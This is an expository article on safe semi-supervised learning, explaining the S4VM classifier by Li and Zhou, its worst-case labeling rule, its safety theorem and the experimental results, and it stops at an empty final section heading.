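# Safe semi-supervised learning at Nanjing University's LAMDA Group: S4VM and the aim that unlabeled data should never hurt

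## Why unlabeled data can make a classifier worse

Safe semi-supervised learning is machine learning research on how to learn from unlabeled data without doing worse than a model trained without it. Yu-Feng Li and Zhi-Hua Zhou began working on the problem in 2010 at LAMDA, a machine learning group at Nanjing University in China. They introduced their best-known solution, a classifier named S4VM, in 2011.

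Supervised learning fits a model to examples that are each labeled with the correct answer. Semi-supervised learning adds unlabeled examples, usually far more of them, mostly because labeling takes so much human work. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien give the example of web pages in *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006). Programs can process billions of pages, but people have to read them to classify them reliably. A project might have twenty pages that someone has sorted by hand into two topics and a hundred thousand that nobody has looked at.

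The hundred thousand unlabeled examples can help because they show where the data lie. In *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning*, Zhou gives the example of a point exactly halfway between one positive and one negative example. With only those two labels, any prediction for the point is a random guess. The unlabeled data may show that it lies in the same cluster as the positive example, which makes "positive" a good guess. This assumes that points in one cluster tend to belong to one class. Where the shape of the data is unrelated to the classes, unlabeled points cannot improve the predictions and may well make them worse.

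### Support vector machines, with and without unlabeled data

S4VM builds on the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes. A linear SVM computes a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ for each point $x$ and predicts class $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of points with score zero. Many boundaries may separate the same training examples, and SVM training picks the one with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. If the nearest examples have scores of $+1$ and $-1$, the margin equals $1/\|w\|$, so a small $\|w\|$ means a wide margin.

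Real classes overlap, so the training procedure allows margin violations but penalizes them with the hinge loss $\ell(y, f(x)) = \max\{0, 1 - y f(x)\}$. A positive example with a score of 2 has a loss of 0. With a score of 0.5, it is on the correct side but inside the margin, and its loss is 0.5; with a score of $-1$, its loss is 2. A supervised SVM minimizes $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ plus a weighted sum of these losses over the labeled examples. The problem is convex, so any minimum a solver reaches is global. Li and Zhou use an SVM trained only on the labeled examples as the baseline for measuring harm.

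A semi-supervised SVM, or S3VM, treats the missing labels as further unknowns. With $l$ labeled points $(x_i, y_i)$ and $u$ unlabeled points $\hat x_j$, the linear version of the objective in Li and Zhou (2011), in *Towards Making Unlabeled Data Never Hurt*, is

$$\min_{w,\,b,\,\hat y}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C_1\sum_{i=1}^{l}\ell(y_i, f(x_i)) + C_2\sum_{j=1}^{u}\ell(\hat y_j, f(\hat x_j)).$$

The term in $\|w\|^2$ controls the margin, and the sum with weight $C_1$ is the loss on the labeled points. The sum with weight $C_2$ is the loss on the unlabeled points under guessed labels $\hat y_j$, each $+1$ or $-1$. The minimization finds these labels and the boundary together. Li and Zhou set $C_1$ to 100 and $C_2$ to 0.1 in their experiments, so a violation by a labeled point added a thousand times as much to the objective as the same violation by an unlabeled one.

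The objective comes with a balance constraint, which keeps the average of the guessed labels within a small number $\beta$ of the average of the known labels. If $\beta = 0.1$ and half the labeled examples are positive, between 45 and 55 percent of the guessed labels must be positive. Without the constraint, the minimization tends to produce a useless solution. Thorsten Joachims notes in a chapter of the volume by Chapelle and colleagues that in text classification, putting every unlabeled document into the same class typically gives a larger margin than any other labeling.

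If the boundary is fixed and the balance constraint is ignored, the label that minimizes an unlabeled point's loss is the class on whose side the point already lies. The loss is then $\max\{0, 1 - |f(\hat x)|\}$, which is zero outside the margin and rises to 1 on the boundary. A boundary through a crowded region has many points inside its margin, so minimizing the objective moves the boundary to where there are few points. The result is a low-density separator. This is how an S3VM expresses the low-density assumption, that the true boundary between the classes runs through sparsely populated regions. The assumption is plausible for handwritten digits, because a shape midway between a 0 and a 1 would be a very elongated zero, which hardly anyone writes. But it has been used more than it has been studied theoretically. In *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, a survey of theoretical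 results, Mey and Loog (2020) knew of no work that formalized the assumption directly and derived guarantees from it.

The same loss makes the problem non-convex. It is highest at the decision boundary and falls on both sides, because an unlabeled point near the boundary can leave the margin in either direction. Twenty unlabeled points allow more than a million labelings, and a search that only lowers the objective may stop at a poor one. Exact methods existed by 2006, but Joachims reports that they could handle fewer than 100 unlabeled examples in reasonable time.

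In *Transductive Inference for Text Classification Using Support Vector Machines*, Joachims (1999) used an approximate algorithm to train the transductive SVM (TSVM), which the LAMDA experiments later used as their comparison method. The algorithm starts from the labels that a supervised SVM assigns to the unlabeled points. It then swaps the labels of one positive and one negative point wherever the swap improves the objective, while gradually raising the weight of the unlabeled points from a small value to the full one. It can handle 100,000 unlabeled examples but is not guaranteed to find the best labeling.

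Transductive learning labels only the unlabeled points at hand, whereas inductive learning produces a rule for any point that may turn up later. For example, when a search engine user marks a few results as relevant, the documents still to classify are already in the database. Li and Zhou designed S4VM for the transductive setting, so its accuracy is measured on the given unlabeled points.

TSVMs can do better or worse than supervised SVMs. Joachims's chapter cites an experiment on news articles in which a TSVM with 16 labeled examples made almost half as many errors as a supervised SVM. In another experiment it cites, on predicting protein function, TSVMs did significantly worse than supervised SVMs. Li and Zhou later found that TSVMs also did significantly worse on many of their own test sets.

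### Where the harm comes from

Well before LAMDA's work began, researchers understood one cause. *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models* (Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo, 2003) analyzed classifiers that model how each class generates its data. It showed that unlabeled data can increase the bias of these classifiers, the error that remains however much data one collects. Cozman and Cohen repeated the argument, with a small fictitious example, in a chapter of a book edited by Chapelle and colleagues.

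The task is to predict a baby's sex from whether the mother craved chocolate and whether she gained more or less than 15 pounds. In the example, 90 percent of mothers of boys and 20 percent of mothers of girls have the craving. Weight gain depends only on the craving, so it adds nothing once the craving is known. The best possible rule predicts a boy if the mother had the craving and a girl if she didn't, and it is wrong 15 percent of the time.

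Now suppose the modeler picks naive Bayes, a model in which the two attributes are independent within each sex. They are not independent here. When trained only on labeled cases, the model still makes the same decisions as the best rule, because its probabilities are somewhat off but fall on the right side of one half. Then the modeler adds enough unlabeled cases to swamp the labeled ones. The estimated share of mothers with low weight gain shifts from 60 to 78 percent for girls and from 25 to 7 percent for boys. The prediction for a mother with a craving and low weight gain flips from boy to girl, and the error rate rises to 22 percent.

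The mathematics behind the drift is short. Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of examples that have labels and $\theta$ the parameters of the model. As the data grow, maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable, settles on the $\theta$ that maximizes

$$\lambda\,E[\log p(x, y \mid \theta)] + (1-\lambda)\,E[\log p(x \mid \theta)].$$

The part with weight $\lambda$ measures how well the model fits the points together with their labels, and the other part measures how well it fits the points alone. If the model is correct, the same value of $\theta$ maximizes both parts, so more data of either kind helps. But the two parts can have different maxima if the model is wrong, and a large amount of unlabeled data then moves the estimate toward the maximum of the part that ignores labels.

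Unlabeled data can help even when the model is wrong. In another of Cozman and Cohen's examples, the model treats two correlated measurements as independent, and unlabeled data raise the error from 7.4 to 8.1 percent. If the sign of the correlation is reversed, unlabeled data lower the error instead. The number of labels matters too. When Cozman and Cohen trained naive Bayes on a real data set, unlabeled data helped with 30 labeled examples and hurt with larger labeled sets. With so few labels, the supervised estimates are so unstable that the stability gained from unlabeled data outweighs the added bias.

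S3VMs face a similar risk, although this analysis does not apply to them directly because an SVM does not model how the data arise. If the classes overlap and the true boundary cuts through a dense region, the unlabeled term of the S3VM objective pushes the learned boundary away from the true one. Even with Li and Zhou's weights of 100 for each labeled example and 0.1 for each unlabeled one, a hundred thousand unlabeled pages would carry five times the total weight of twenty labeled ones. The unlabeled data may also differ from the labeled data, for instance by containing classes that have no labeled examples. *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that such mismatched data can push performance well below the supervised baseline.

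Errors in guessed labels can also spread. The oldest semi-supervised method, self-training, fits a model to the labeled examples, uses it to label some of the unlabeled ones, adds these to the training set and fits the model again. A wrong label added in one round is treated as correct in the next. The boundary shifts to fit it, so neighboring points can get the same wrong label and join the training set too. TSVM can revise its guesses by swapping labels, but it too starts with the mistakes of a supervised SVM.

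Graph-based methods have a similar risk. They connect each point to the points most similar to it and spread labels along the connections. Zhou stresses that their performance depends heavily on how the graph is built. If the similarity measure links a cluster of one class to a cluster of the other, labels spread across the link and a whole cluster can be mislabeled.

Even when the low-density assumption is true, several boundaries can satisfy it, and a semi-supervised SVM (S3VM) may pick the wrong one. S4VM addresses this problem. Suppose the data form four equal clumps at the corners of a square, with one positive label in the top left clump and one negative label in the bottom right. A vertical boundary and a horizontal boundary through the middle both pass through empty space and fit both labels, but they disagree about the other two clumps, which hold half of all the points. If the vertical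 boundary is the true one, an S3VM that picks it labels every point correctly, while an S3VM that picks the horizontal one is right half the time. A supervised SVM uses only the two labeled points, so it draws the diagonal between them, which cuts through the two disputed clumps and gets about three quarters of the points right. The S3VM can therefore be about 25 percentage points more accurate or less accurate than the supervised SVM, depending on which boundary it picks, and the two labels give no basis for choosing between them.

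Li and Zhou point out that with so few labels, the separator with the lowest S3VM objective value may not be the one closest to the truth. S4VM therefore keeps several candidate separators and chooses labels by how well they would do if the least favorable candidate were the true one.

### Four meanings of "safe"

In this literature, a semi-supervised method is safe if it does not perform worse than the supervised baseline. This definition leaves the performance measure open, and Li and Liang (2019), in *Safe semi-supervised learning*, list the diversity of performance measures among the field's safety issues, along with poor data and uncertainty about the model. Even when the measure is accuracy, "not worse" can mean several things.

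In the strictest sense, "never worse" means that on a particular set of labeled and unlabeled points, the method labels at least as many of the unlabeled points correctly as the supervised SVM does. Li and Zhou prove a guarantee of this type for S4VM, under a condition on the candidate separators.

Li and Zhou's experiments support the claim that their method is never significantly worse than the baseline over repeated trials, which is weaker than the claim that it is never worse. They repeated their experiments 30 times and compared the two methods with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference between them is larger than chance variation would explain. A method can pass this test and still lose to the baseline on many of the 30 trials. It can also pass because a real loss is too small for the test to distinguish from chance.

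"No worse on average" is a claim about mean accuracy, over repeated draws or over a group of data sets, so gains can offset losses. If accuracy rises by five points on each of two data sets and falls by ten on a third, the mean is unchanged, but someone who has only the third data set still loses ten points.

Finally, a guarantee may cover only the loss on the labeled training data. The semi-supervised model then fits the labeled examples at least as well as the supervised model does, but the guarantee does not constrain its predictions for other points. In the square of four clumps, the vertical, horizontal and diagonal boundaries can all fit the two labeled points with zero loss, but their accuracies on the unlabeled points are 100, 50 and about 75 percent, respectively.

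## How S4VM chooses labels by their worst case

### An earlier method: filtering the labels of an S3VM

Before developing the method now called S4VM, Li and Zhou tried a simpler approach. They trained a supervised SVM and an S3VM, and accepted the S3VM's label for a point only if a separate analysis of the data supported it. *Improving Semi-Supervised Support Vector Machines through Unlabeled Instances Selection* (Li and Zhou, 2011) calls this method S3VM-us, where "us" stands for unlabeled instance selection. The preprint *S4VM* (Li and Zhou, 2010) had described the same method under the name S4VM. In 2011 they retitled the preprint and gave that name to the current method.

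The separate analysis is hierarchical clustering, which uses no labels. It starts with each point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose nearest members are closest, until only one cluster remains. For every point that the SVM and the S3VM label differently, S3VM-us counts the merges until the point first shares a cluster with a positive labeled example ($p$) and until it first shares one with a negative labeled example ($n$). If a point joins a positive example after 600 merges and a negative one after 850, then $n - p = 250$, which is evidence that the point is positive.

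S3VM-us considers only the disputed points for which $p$ and $n$ differ by at least a tenth of the total number of points. With 1,000 points, the difference must be at least 100. To check the S3VM against the clustering, the method adds up the differences for the points where the two agree on the class and subtracts the differences for the points where they don't. If the total is zero or more, all the points that met the threshold get the S3VM's labels, even those where the clustering disagrees. Otherwise they all get the SVM's labels. Disputed points below the threshold always get the SVM's labels.

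In the preprint, Li and Zhou gave a theoretical reason for counting merges. Suppose that each cluster in the data belongs to one class and contains at least one labeled example, and that the gaps between clusters are wider than any distance bridged by merges inside a cluster. Then every point joins the rest of its own cluster before it joins a point from another cluster, and the sign of $n - p$ gives the right class for every unlabeled point. Real data may not meet these conditions, so the method needs the threshold and the check. The published paper leaves out the proof and describes the method as heuristic.

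Li and Zhou tested S3VM-us on 22 data sets, with 10 or 100 labeled examples and with either a linear SVM or one with a Gaussian kernel, which allows curved boundaries. They repeated each of the 88 resulting experiments 30 times, using TSVM as the S3VM. They also built two simpler filters for comparison. S3VM-c divides the data into 50 clusters and accepts the S3VM's labels in a cluster if both classifiers favor the same class there and the S3VM favors it more strongly. S3VM-p spreads the known labels over a graph and accepts the S3VM's labels where the graph supports them with the most confidence. The table counts the settings in which each method was significantly better than the supervised SVM, not significantly different, or significantly worse.

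| Method | 10 labels: better / no difference / worse | 100 labels: better / no difference / worse |
|---|---|---|
| TSVM | 18 / 18 / 8 | 7 / 18 / 19 |
| S3VM-c | 14 / 29 / 1 | 21 / 16 / 7 |
| S3VM-p | 7 / 25 / 12 | 8 / 25 / 11 |
| S3VM-us | 12 / 32 / 0 | 8 / 36 / 0 |

S3VM-us was never significantly worse than the SVM, but in 68 of the 88 settings it was not significantly better either. On USPS, a set of handwritten digits, with 10 labels and a linear SVM, TSVM lowered accuracy from 80.0 to 69.4 percent, while S3VM-us kept it at 80.0. On the g241c data set, TSVM raised accuracy from 53.2 to 78.9 percent, but S3VM-us raised it only to 53.5. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 or 0.3 brought the results even closer to the SVM's. In the 2015 journal article on S4VM, Li and Zhou say they looked for another method because these gains were small.

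### Finding several candidate separators

S3VM-us starts from the labels of a single S3VM. S4VM starts from several low-density separators, each of which fits the labeled examples and gives its own labels to the unlabeled points. To find $T$ of them, Li and Zhou minimize

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} h(f_t, \hat y_t) + M\,\Omega(\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_T),$$

where $h(f_t, \hat y_t)$ is the S3VM objective for separator $f_t$ with labeling $\hat y_t$. The term $\Omega$ counts the pairs of labelings that are too similar, and $M$ is a large constant, 100,000 in the experiments. Two labelings are too similar if $\hat y_t \cdot \hat y_s / u \ge 1 - \varepsilon$. The left side is the share of unlabeled points on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. With the chosen $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, the penalty therefore applies when two candidates differ on 2.5 percent of the points or fewer, which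 is 25 points out of 1,000. Without this term, all $T$ separators could settle on the same boundary.

Li and Zhou built two versions of this search. One uses simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a poor local minimum. It looks for three separators at once, starting from random labels. A local search trains an SVM on each labeling, then flips single labels wherever this lowers the objective, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The algorithm then alters the labelings at random and runs the local search again. It accepts the new result if the objective has fallen, and with probability $\exp(-\Delta/P)$ if the objective has risen by $\Delta$. The "temperature" $P$ starts at 1 and halves after about 300 rejections, which makes the algorithm less likely to accept a worse result. The search stops once $P$ is no higher than $10^{-8}$, after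 27 halvings and about 8,000 rejections. This version is slow because each rejection requires its own local search.

The other version is faster. It draws 100 random labelings and improves each one separately by training an SVM on the labels, updating them to suit the new boundary, and repeating until they stop changing. The S3VM objective has many local minima, which are an obstacle in an ordinary S3VM but useful here because they lead different starts to different separators. A clustering algorithm then sorts the 100 results into 10 groups of similar labelings, and S4VM keeps the labeling with the lowest objective value in each group as a candidate.

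The RSSL package, which contains a port of this version to R, draws 80 of its 100 sets of starting labels at random. It makes the other 20 by copying the supervised SVM's labels and flipping each one with a probability of 20 percent. It usually adds one more set that uses the SVM's labels unchanged. To meet the balance constraint when it updates the labels, the port ranks the points by score, labels a fixed share at the top positive and a fixed share at the bottom negative, and labels the rest by the sign of their scores.

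### Scoring a labeling

S4VM now has a set of candidate labelings $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_T$ and the labels $y^{\text{svm}}$ from the supervised SVM. Let $y^*$ be the true labels and $y$ any labeling that S4VM might return. Li and Zhou compare $y$ with the SVM by two quantities:

- $\text{earn}(y, y^*, y^{\text{svm}})$ is the number of points that $y$ gets right and the SVM gets wrong.
- $\text{lose}(y, y^*, y^{\text{svm}})$ is the number of points that $y$ gets wrong and the SVM gets right.

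The score is

$$J(y, y^*, y^{\text{svm}}) = \text{earn}(y, y^*, y^{\text{svm}}) - \lambda\,\text{lose}(y, y^*, y^{\text{svm}}).$$

The parameter $\lambda$ determines how much a new mistake counts relative to a corrected one. Li and Zhou set it to 3 for the sampling version, so a labeling must correct three of the SVM's mistakes to make up for each one it introduces.

Nobody can compute this score directly, because the true labels are unknown. S4VM therefore puts each candidate in the place of $y^*$ in turn and takes the lowest of the resulting scores. It looks for the labeling whose lowest score is highest:

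$$\bar y = \arg\max_{y \in \{\pm 1\}^u}\ \min_{\hat y \in \{\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_T\}} J(y, \hat y, y^{\text{svm}}).$$

This is a maximin rule. The labeling $\bar y$ need not be one of the candidates, because the maximum is over all possible labelings of the $u$ points.

Suppose there are five unlabeled points and the SVM labels them all positive. Candidate A labels points 1, 2 and 3 negative, and candidate B labels points 1, 2 and 4 negative. With $\lambda = 3$, the main options score as follows.

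| Points changed to negative | Score if A is true | Score if B is true | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Changing points 1 and 2 adds 2 to the score whichever candidate is true. Also changing point 3 would add 1 if A is true, but if B is true it would introduce a mistake with a penalty of 3 and lower the score to −1. S4VM therefore changes only points 1 and 2. If A is true, the SVM has only points 4 and 5 right, so S4VM raises the accuracy from 2/5 to 4/5. The accuracy rises by the same amount if B is true. An S3VM that adopted A's labels would get 5/5 if A is true and 3/5 if B is true.

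With $\lambda = 1$, changing all four points would also have a worst case of 2, because three corrections and one new mistake leave a net gain of two. The larger $\lambda$ used here penalizes the new mistake more, which breaks the tie in favor of changing fewer points.

The rule can also lead S4VM to change nothing. In the square of four clumps, each point in the two disputed clumps has the same label as the SVM's under one candidate and the opposite label under the other. Changing the SVM's label adds 1 to the score under one candidate and subtracts 3 under the other, so any set of changes lowers the sum of the two scores and makes at least one of them negative. S4VM therefore returns the SVM's labels, which avoids the loss an S3VM risks but gives up the possible gain. To improve on the SVM, S4VM needs points that several candidates label differently from the SVM.

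### The safety theorem

Li and Zhou's Theorem 1 guarantees that $\bar y$ is at least as accurate as the supervised SVM on the unlabeled points if the true labeling $y^*$ is one of the candidates and $\lambda \ge 1$. The proof takes four steps.

1. The SVM's own labeling has a score of 0 against every candidate. It changes no labels, so it neither gains nor loses anything relative to itself.
2. S4VM could have chosen the SVM's labeling, and it chose the labeling with the highest worst-case score. The worst-case score of $\bar y$ is therefore at least 0.
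3. The true labeling is among the candidates, so the score of $\bar y$ against the truth is at least as high as its worst-case score. It follows that $J(\bar y, y^*, y^{\text{svm}}) \ge 0$.
4. This means that $\text{earn} \ge \lambda\,\text{lose}$, and since $\lambda \ge 1$, $\text{earn} \ge \text{lose}$. S4VM corrects at least as many labels as it spoils.

The proof doesn't depend on knowing which candidate is true, or on the true one having the lowest S3VM objective. With $\lambda = 3$, it guarantees at least three corrections for every new mistake, which is a stronger result than the theorem. With $\lambda$ below 1, the last step would fail. With $\lambda = 0.5$, for instance, a labeling with one correction and two new mistakes would score 0, although it is less accurate than the SVM's.

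Mey and Loog (2019), in *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning*, say the crucial assumption is that the true labels are among the candidates. In S4VM, this amounts to the low-density assumption, because the candidates come from low-density separators. Mey and Loog point out that the same procedure could work with other assumptions if it used a different set of candidate labelings.

Unlike the original, their restatement of the method picks the final labeling only from the candidates. The second step of the guarantee's proof then fails unless the SVM's labeling is also a candidate. Suppose there are two candidates, one that differs from the SVM only on point 1 and another that differs only on point 2. The original rule keeps the SVM's labels, because either change could add a mistake without correcting one. A rule restricted to the candidates has to pick one of them, and if the other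 is correct, it makes two mistakes where the SVM makes one.

### Computing the labels

With only 50 unlabeled points there are already more than $10^{15}$ possible labelings, so S4VM cannot try them all. But $J$ is a linear function of the labels, since each point contributes to the score separately. For a candidate $\hat y$,

$$\text{earn} = \sum_{j=1}^{u} \frac{1 + y_j \hat y_j}{2}\cdot\frac{1 - y^{\text{svm}}_j \hat y_j}{2}, \qquad \text{lose} = \sum_{j=1}^{u} \frac{1 - y_j \hat y_j}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + y^{\text{svm}}_j \hat y_j}{2}.$$

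Each fraction is 1 or 0, depending on whether two labels match. Li and Zhou write the score against candidate $t$ as $c_t \cdot y + d_t$, where $c_t$ and $d_t$ depend only on the candidate, the SVM's labels and $\lambda$. The maximin problem is then to maximize $\theta$ subject to $\theta \le c_t \cdot y + d_t$ for every $t$.

If each label could take any value between −1 and 1, this would be a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. S4VM solves this relaxed version and then rounds each value to the nearer of −1 and 1. Rounding can lower the worst-case score, so S4VM compares the rounded labeling with the SVM's and returns the SVM's labels if the rounded one scores lower. The result may not be the best possible labeling, but the proof shows that any labeling with a worst-case score of at least 0 is safe under the same conditions.

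The RSSL port makes this comparison before rounding, using the value of $\theta$ from the relaxed problem. The SVM's labels are an allowed solution with a value of 0, so the best $\theta$ is never negative, apart from numerical error. The check therefore cannot detect a labeling that rounding made worse than the SVM's, so the port lacks this part of the guarantee.

S4VM decides the labels point by point, so no single boundary has to produce them. The final labels may not correspond to any linear classifier even if all the candidates are linear, according to *Safe Semi-supervised Support Vector Machine (S4VM)*, the documentation page for RSSL's port. The original method is transductive, but Li and Zhou's 2015 article extends it to make predictions for unseen points.

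A user who knows how likely each candidate is to be true can replace the worst case with an average weighted by these probabilities. Changing a label then gains 1 if the true candidate has the new label and loses $\lambda$ if it does not. The change is worthwhile only if the candidates with the new label have a combined probability above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 75 percent for $\lambda = 3$. This gives up the worst-case guarantee, because a labeling with a good average can still do worse than the SVM if an unlikely candidate is true.

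### When the supervised SVM is already right

The guarantee does not hold if the true labeling is not a candidate. In the five-point example, suppose the SVM was right about all five points and both candidates were wrong. S4VM still changes points 1 and 2, because the change would raise accuracy if either candidate were correct, and the actual accuracy falls from 5/5 to 3/5.

Adding the SVM's own labeling to the candidates would extend the theorem to the case in which the SVM is right, but S4VM would then always return the SVM's labels, however strongly the other candidates agreed that some of them were wrong. If the SVM's labels are true, a labeling that changes $k$ of them corrects no mistakes, so earn is 0, and makes $k$ new ones, so lose is $k$. Its score is then $-\lambda k$, which is negative for any $k$ above 0, while changing nothing has a worst-case score of 0.

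A candidate that is close to the SVM has a milder effect. If it differs from the SVM on $d$ points, a labeling that changes $k$ labels can gain at most $d$ under that candidate and makes at least $k - d$ new mistakes. Its score is at most $d - \lambda(k - d)$. S4VM never returns a labeling whose worst-case score is negative, so $k$ cannot exceed $d(1 + 1/\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 3$, one candidate that differs from the SVM on 30 points limits S4VM to 40 changes, even if there are 100,000 unlabeled points. Adding candidates makes it more likely that the true labeling is among them, but can also leave S4VM less room to improve on the SVM.

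## How S4VM did in tests, and what its guarantee depends on

In 2011, Li and Zhou tested S4VM on 23 data sets of 232 to 1,500 examples each. Seven were standard benchmarks for semi-supervised learning, and sixteen came from the UCI repository, a public archive. The classifiers had 10 or 100 labeled examples and used a linear or Gaussian kernel. Li and Zhou repeated each experiment 30 times and compared every method with the supervised SVM in a paired t-test at the 95 percent level.

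They also tried three simpler ways of using S4VM's candidate separators. The first picks the separator with the lowest S3VM objective, the second lets all of them vote with equal weight, and the third picks the most accurate one. The third is impossible in practice because it requires the true labels. The table gives the results for the sampling version of S4VM.

| Method | 10 labels: better / no difference / worse | 100 labels: better / no difference / worse |
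|---|---|---|
| TSVM | 13 / 19 / 12 | 10 / 17 / 17 |
| Candidate with lowest objective | 8 / 30 / 6 | 15 / 26 / 3 |
| Equal vote of candidates | 7 / 22 / 15 | 8 / 24 / 12 |
| Most accurate candidate | 28 / 15 / 1 | 23 / 20 / 1 |
| S4VM | 12 / 32 / 0 | 14 / 30 / 0 |

The counts for each method add up to 44, although 23 data sets and two kernels make 46 settings. Li and Zhou do not explain the difference.

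S4VM was the only method that was never significantly worse than the SVM. This was also true of its slower version, which uses simulated annealing, but Li and Zhou ran that version on only 12 of the UCI data sets, with a Gaussian kernel. It was significantly better than the SVM on three of them with 10 labels and on one with 100. TSVM was significantly worse than the SVM on four with 10 labels and on seven with 100.

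The average gains were small. With 10 labels and a linear kernel, average accuracy over all the data sets was 71.3 percent for the SVM, 71.8 for S4VM and 72.2 for TSVM. With a Gaussian kernel, the figures were 69.7, 70.6 and 71.3. So with 10 labels, TSVM did slightly better on average than S4VM, despite its losses. With 100 labels, S4VM had the highest average for both kernels.

Results on single data sets varied much more, as these examples show (accuracy in percent).

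| Data set | Kernel | Labels | SVM | TSVM | S4VM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g241c | linear | 10 | 54.5 | 78.3 | 54.6 |
| Digit1 | Gaussian | 10 | 57.2 | 84.2 | 63.6 |
| USPS | Gaussian | 10 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 80.1 |
| optdigits | linear | 10 | 92.2 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| USPS | Gaussian | 100 | 83.1 | 91.7 | 91.0 |

On g241c, S4VM missed a gain of almost 24 points, partly because of its caution and partly because its search did not find a separator as good as TSVM's. Its most accurate candidate averaged only 60.6 percent. On Digit1, the search did find good separators, and the most accurate averaged 82.5 percent, but S4VM made little use of them.

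S4VM was not very sensitive to its settings. On five data sets with 10 labels, Li and Zhou tried 100 to 300 random starts, 10 to 30 candidates and values of $\lambda$ from 2 to 5, and found no significant loss.

### What "never significantly worse" leaves open

S4VM's average accuracy was below the SVM's in 19 of the 92 combinations of data set, kernel and number of labels. Most of these drops were a few tenths of a point. The largest was on a data set about liver disorders, where accuracy fell from 64.3 to 63.1 percent with a linear kernel and 100 labels.

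The test can easily miss a drop of this size. With 30 repeats, a paired t-test detects an average difference only if it exceeds about 0.37 standard deviations of the individual differences. If those differences have a standard deviation of 4 points, an average loss of 1.4 points isn't significant. But if S4VM and the SVM were equally accurate everywhere, chance alone would produce about two significant losses in 92 tests. S4VM had none, which is good evidence that it seldom did much harm on these data sets.

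In the abstract of their 2015 article, Li and Zhou claimed more cautiously that S4VMs "rarely perform worse" than supervised SVMs. Both claims are about accuracy, and the group later found that S4VM could perform worse than the SVM on other measures.

### Why S4VM worked when its theorem did not apply

The safety theorem assumes that the true labeling is among the candidates. If it had been, the most accurate candidate would have labeled every point correctly, but with 10 labeled examples and a linear kernel, that candidate averaged 74.0 percent accuracy. Li and Zhou acknowledge that a low-density separator seldom produced the true labels, so their theorem cannot explain most of their results.

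In some tests, even the most accurate candidate was worse than the SVM. On USPS with 10 labels and a Gaussian kernel, that candidate averaged 77.7 percent accuracy and the SVM averaged 80.0, but S4VM reached 80.1. In tests of the annealing version with 100 labels, the most accurate candidate was significantly worse than the SVM on six of the 12 data sets, while S4VM was not significantly worse on any.

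Li and Zhou point out that the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. They explain S4VM's advantage over single separators by comparing it to ensemble methods, which combine several models. If the models err on different points, the majority can be right on a point that one model gets wrong.

This can be only part of the explanation, because the equal vote is also an ensemble and was significantly worse than the SVM in 27 settings. Unlike the equal vote, S4VM starts with the SVM's labels and changes them only with broad support from the candidates. Its worst-case score is never negative, so with $\lambda = 3$ every candidate, not just a majority, must agree with at least three of the changes for each one it disagrees with.

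This requirement also means that the candidates can contain some errors without making S4VM less accurate than the SVM. If S4VM changes 40 labels, each candidate agrees with at least 30 of the changes. If one candidate is wrong about no more than 10 of those 40 points, at least 20 of the changes are correct, and S4VM is at least as accurate as the SVM. In general, one candidate needs to be right about at least three quarters of the points that S4VM changes, however many mistakes it makes elsewhere. This condition is much weaker than the theorem's, but the published results do not show how often it held.

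Under either condition, the guarantee is transductive, so it covers only the unlabeled points that S4VM received.

### Why a guarantee needs an assumption

A useful guarantee is impossible for SVMs without some condition on the true labels. Krijthe and Loog (2016) proved this for a broad class of linear classifiers in *The Pessimistic Limits and Possibilities of Margin-based Losses in Semi-supervised Learning*. They judge a classifier by the loss $\phi$ that it minimizes in training, summed over the labeled and unlabeled points.

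Let $R(w)$ be the supervised objective, $w_{\text{sup}}$ the supervised classifier that minimizes it, and $z_j = \pm 1$ a possible true label for the unlabeled point $x_j$. Replacing $w_{\text{sup}}$ with another classifier $w$ changes the total by

$$D(w, z) = \big[R(w) - R(w_{\text{sup}})\big] + \sum_{j=1}^{u}\big[\phi(z_j\,x_j \cdot w) - \phi(z_j\,x_j \cdot w_{\text{sup}})\big].$$

Krijthe and Loog call a method safe if $D \le 0$ for every possible labeling $z$. They prove that if the loss is decreasing and $w_{\text{sup}}$ is the only minimizer of $R$, no safe method can improve on the supervised classifier under any labeling. A decreasing loss never rises as a point's score moves further toward the correct side. The SVM's hinge loss and the logistic regression loss are both decreasing.

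The proof constructs a labeling under which the new classifier is worse. Suppose an unlabeled point's score moves from 0.5 to −0.5. The hinge loss rises from 0.5 to 1.5 if the point's true label is positive, and falls from 1.5 to 0.5 if it is negative. With any decreasing loss, a change in score that helps under one label cannot also help under the other, so each unlabeled point has at least one label under which the new classifier does no better than the old one. If all the points have those labels, the sum in the formula is at least 0. The first bracket is positive because any classifier other than $w_{\text{sup}}$ has a higher supervised objective, so the total loss rises.

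The same is true of accuracy, the subject of Li and Zhou's theorem. If every labeling is possible, the SVM's own labels may be the true ones, so only a method that always returns those labels is safe in all cases.

This doesn't contradict S4VM's safety theorem, because the theorem covers only the candidate labelings. A thousand unlabeled points have about $10^{301}$ possible labelings, and the sampling version of S4VM protects against 10 of them. Krijthe and Loog agree that S4VM can guarantee safe improvements if its low-density assumption holds. They object that the assumption can't be tested, and that a safe semi-supervised SVM is impossible without it.

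The few labeled examples cannot test this assumption because all the candidates fit them well, but more labels could. If a candidate is wrong about 10 percent of the points, 50 extra labels chosen at random would have a more than 99 percent chance of revealing at least one of its mistakes. But training the supervised SVM on those labels would make it a stronger baseline and reduce the need for S4VM.

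### What unlabeled data can and cannot establish

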